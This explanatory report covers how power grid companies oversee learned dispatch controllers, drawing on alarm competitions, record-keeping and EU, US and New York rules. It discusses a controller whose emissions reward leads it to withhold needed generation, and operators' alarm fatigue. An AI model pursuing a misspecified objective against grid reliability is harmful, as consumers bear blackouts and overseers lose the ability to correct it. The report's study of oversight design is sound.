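Proofs and tests don't rule out every failure, so grid companies also rely on people to stop a learned controller that is about to do harm. Whether people can do this depends largely on how fast the controller acts.

### What an operator can oversee at each time scale

| Decision | Time available | What a person can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respond to a jump in frequency or voltage | Milliseconds to seconds | Choose the settings beforehand, study the records afterwards |
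| Recalculate dispatch | Five minutes | Watch the results and intervene if they look wrong |
| Relieve an expected overload | Ten minutes to an hour | Study a proposal, then approve or change it |
| Start or stop a large plant | Hours | Compare alternatives and wait for a better forecast |

In the Iberian blackout, the grid collapsed 27 seconds after the loss of the transformer near Granada. Nobody could have approved a response in that time. People exercise authority over a fast controller by deciding how it will respond, within what limits, and when to take it out of service.

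Operators don't approve every five-minute dispatch either. In the western US market, they rarely step in to curtail wind and solar plants themselves.

Decisions to start or shut down plants leave much more time for human approval, and they are where a controller with an emissions objective is most likely to withhold generation. In the earlier reserve example, a controller proposes at noon to keep the coal plant off. Waiting ten minutes for approval would do almost no harm. An operator told only that the proposal saves 50 t of CO2 an hour is likely to approve it. The operator also needs to know that the grid would have 100 MW of reserve instead of 200, and that the plant takes six hours to start. If the wind is due to drop at six o'clock and the operator rejects the proposal at two, the plant would not be ready until eight.

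Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. For a proposed shutdown, the safer default is usually to leave the plant running.

### Too many alarms and too much trust

In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) warn that a controller can alert operators too often, or work so reliably that they stop paying attention.

Even an accurate alarm can produce mostly false warnings if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a controller proposes an action every five minutes, or 288 a day, and one proposal in 10,000 is harmful. An alarm that catches 90% of the harmful proposals and wrongly flags 1% of the others goes off about three times a day. About one alarm in 112 is real, and a real one comes about every 39 days. Operators would soon have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false.

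Without an alarm, an operator who approved everything would be right 9,999 times out of 10,000. Checking a proposal would rarely reveal an error, so approval could become a formality. Marot and colleagues call the result the out-of-the-loop effect, in which operators who suddenly have to step in don't know what the problem is or where it is. Grid companies could measure this by inserting harmful proposals into training exercises and counting how many the operators reject.

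### The 2021 competition on calling for help

RTE and its partners added an alarm task to the 2021 L2RPN competition, which attracted 100 participants. Controllers had to run a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks and warn an operator when they were about to fail. Marot and colleagues did not expect grid companies to use fully autonomous controllers soon, so they wanted controllers that could tell people when to take over.

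No real operators took part. The organisers represented an operator's attention as a budget, a, which changed at each five-minute step:

- aₜ₊₁ = aₜ − 1 if the controller raised an alarm
- aₜ₊₁ = min(3, aₜ + 1.5/288) otherwise

A controller needed a budget of at least 1 to raise an alarm. With a full budget, it could raise three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours before raising another. For each alarm, it had to identify which one of three regions it expected trouble in.

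An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before the failure. The organisers considered later alarms useless, because an operator would have no time to study the problem, and earlier ones too vague. The ideal was 35 minutes. For a failure t minutes after the alarm, the paper gives the score as

S = 100 · (1 − |35 − t| / 25) · F

where F is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. A controller that completed the week received 100, and one that failed without a valid alarm received −200. The overall score was

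0.3 × alarm score + 0.7 × operating-cost score

| | Winner | Runner-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Operating-cost score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Weeks completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner looked up to four steps ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads more readily and used up its alarm budget more often. In one scenario, it used the last of that budget on an alarm more than an hour before the grid failed, which was too early to count.

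The controllers were poor at locating the trouble. The published scores for individual alarms don't match the printed formula unless its fraction is squared. For example, the published score for an alarm 45 minutes ahead that names the wrong region is 56, which is what the squared formula gives, while the printed one gives 40. If the squared formula is the one that was used, only one of the nine valid alarms from the two controllers named the right region, which is no better than guessing.

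Many of the missed warnings followed sudden line failures, which left the controller too little time to give a warning. Marot and colleagues conclude that neither controller was yet trustworthy enough.

They also tested simple alarm rules on 24 month-long scenarios. A rule that reacted to overloads after a line failure gave a valid warning in 14 scenarios when the controller did nothing, but in only 10 when an expert program ran the grid. Adding a simulation of possible line failures raised these figures to 21 and 13. The expert program solved some problems itself, so the rule wasted its alarm budget on unnecessary warnings. The program's remaining failures also tended to have more complicated causes. A more capable controller may therefore be harder to supervise with simple alarms.

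The competition measured whether alerts to the operator came at the right time. No operator responded to them, so the results don't show whether one could have kept the grid running, or would have trusted the controller too much. The time window also suits overloaded lines better than reserve shortages, because a warning 35 minutes before a shortage would come too late to start, for example, a coal plant that needs six hours.

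### Who sets the objective and who may change it

When an operator rejects a bad proposal, the objective that produced it doesn't change, so the controller may propose the same thing the next day.

In Australia's conventional dispatch program, AEMO is responsible for the penalty factors, and once it enters a new one, the next dispatch run can use it.

The weights in a learned controller's reward take effect during training. If control-room staff find that the controller gives reserve too little weight, they can reject its proposals or tighten the shield, but they usually can't correct the weight the same day because engineers must first retrain and retest the controller. These engineers may work for a software supplier, which has no duty to keep the grid running.

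It would make sense for the grid company to approve the objective, even if a supplier drafts it, and to name the people who may change it. The company's approval should also cover the discount factor γ, because it affects whether the controller saves battery energy for the evening.

### Records needed to reconstruct a decision

After an incident, investigators need to know what data the controller received, what it did with them and what people did next. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct this for their AI systems. This is one person's judgement, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

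*The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) points out that AI decisions are hard to reproduce because they can depend on random choices as well as on data, configurations and policies. Many grid controllers trained with PPO have this problem because they draw their actions at random. Investigators need the result of the draw, or the number that started the random sequence, to repeat the decision exactly.

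Suppose investigators want to know why a controller left the coal plant off. Each possible fault requires different records.

| Possible fault | Records that would reveal it |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong objective | The reward formula, weights, discount factor and limits used in training, with the names of those who approved them |
| Wrong model | The simulator version and its plant data, such as start-up times |
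| Conditions unlike training | The range of weather and demand in the training data |
| Bad measurement | The readings and forecasts as the controller received them, next to later corrections |
| Harmful interaction | The commands of other controllers, with synchronised times |
| Human error | What the operator's screen showed, and when the operator approved, changed or rejected the proposal |

The records should also include the exact version of the neural network, the action it proposed, the shield's result and the command that reached the plant. Investigators could then rerun the same network with one input changed. If the network starts the coal plant once they correct a false meter reading, the reading probably caused the error. If it still leaves the plant off with every input corrected, they can compare the rewards for starting the plant and leaving it off.

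Records of a controller's decisions are probably easy to store. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If each record contains 5,000 numbers of 8 bytes, a year's records take up about 4.2 gigabytes. Keeping old versions of the simulator in working order is probably harder.

The records have to be made at the time of the decision. An advice article in Utility Dive about AI for network security argues that inventing an explanation for auditors afterwards may be worse than admitting there is none. The same applies to dispatch, because people who already know that the wind dropped can easily find a plausible reason for what the controller did.

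### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU AI Act apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply, according to the European Commission's guidance page *Critical Infrastructure*, which refers to draft guidelines.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, lists three conditions. The system must be a safety component, it must serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the company using it must be a designated critical entity. A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm. The draft excludes systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost.

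None of the Commission's electricity examples is a controller that dispatches plants or switches lines itself. The closest high-risk example is a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution and grid stability. The Commission doesn't class demand forecasts as high-risk, although a forecast that is too low can leave a needed plant off. It also excludes a supervised system that forecasts grid imbalances, even though it acknowledges that errors could lead to poor dispatch and affect the grid's stability.

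The road-traffic examples suggest how the Commission might treat a controller that acts directly. Software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while software that only analyses traffic flow is not. By analogy, a controller that switches lines to prevent overloads could be high-risk. A controller that minimises emissions might count as an optimiser, even if it can turn off a plant the grid needs, in which case the shield that restrains it could be high-risk while the controller is not.

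The rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management. The new date is fixed regardless of when the rest are published, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

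Systems already in use before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes, according to McCann FitzGerald.

Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for high-risk systems cover risk management, data governance and human oversight. Companies that use such systems also have duties on staff competence and training, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). These duties mostly concern process. A company could find a misspecified objective through a careful risk assessment, but the duties do not specify how much weight to give reserve or unserved demand.

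### North American reliability standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) administers mandatory reliability standards, and the federal regulator FERC enforces them in the United States. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) discusses how these standards affect companies that let AI make operating decisions. It is still unsettled whether a violation caused by an AI decision exposes a company to the same enforcement as one caused by a person. Penalties can apply even to unintentional violations, and regulators consider whether the company self-reported the problem and had a compliance programme.

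NERC's security standards require controls on who can access important grid computers and how their software changes. A company that often retrains its controller may find these requirements hard to meet. According to a post on Energy Central, a newer standard, CIP-015-1, requires documented processes for detecting and evaluating unusual network activity, and companies must comply by October 2028. The standard could help catch an attacker who falsifies measurements, but it doesn't concern a controller's objective.

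Some plant owners are paid for promising capacity or reserve. Mondaq notes that they face financial penalties if AI-optimised bidding or dispatch leaves them unable to deliver during a shortage. Including these penalties in a controller's reward creates an incentive to keep the plant available. The strength of that incentive depends on the size of the penalty, which may be well below what a blackout costs consumers.

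### New York's inquiry into utilities' use of AI

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The order opened an inquiry and contains no findings about whether the utilities' systems are safe, although Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit in a headline. The first reports were due within 60 days. The utilities then have to report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), and the commission will use the reports to decide what further rules it needs.

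The commission's concerns include false output, bias, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. It plans to compare the utilities' procedures with common frameworks for AI governance. Its definition of an AI system refers to "human-defined objectives", but the reported requirements don't include disclosing those objectives. An inventory could therefore list a dispatch controller without showing how the controller weighs emissions against reserve.

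The AI uses that Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility, described to Utility Dive include customer service, inspections and finding equipment faults early. These mostly inform people and don't control the grid.

### The case for and against tighter rules

Supporters of more regulation argue that the public can't judge risks it has no information about. In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the state's utility regulator to review utilities' use of AI, including each system and the level of human oversight. Tong said that utilities were already using AI but that the extent was not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). Coleman acknowledged that AI could save customers money but said that savings should not come at the expense of safety or reliability.

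By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly bought time. The argument is about AI in general, but it partly applies to grids. Extra duties could discourage companies from using a shield or an alarm that would make the grid safer. The exemption for older systems might also lead a company to keep a flawed controller unchanged, if correcting its reward could count as a significant change in design.

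Rules can also measure the wrong thing. Spain's hourly checks on voltage control, for example, gave little information about how a plant would respond within seconds. A rule requiring a person to approve every action could fail in the same way if operators approved hundreds of proposals a day without studying them.

A narrower rule would apply only to controllers that can start, stop or dispatch plants. Grid companies would have to disclose the objective and its limits to the regulator, name who may change them, and keep the records needed to repeat a decision. This would address withheld generation more directly than a general inventory of AI, and the records would be cheap to store. AEMO already publishes its penalty factors, and a regulator could keep more sensitive details confidential if companies object that power plant owners could exploit a published objective.
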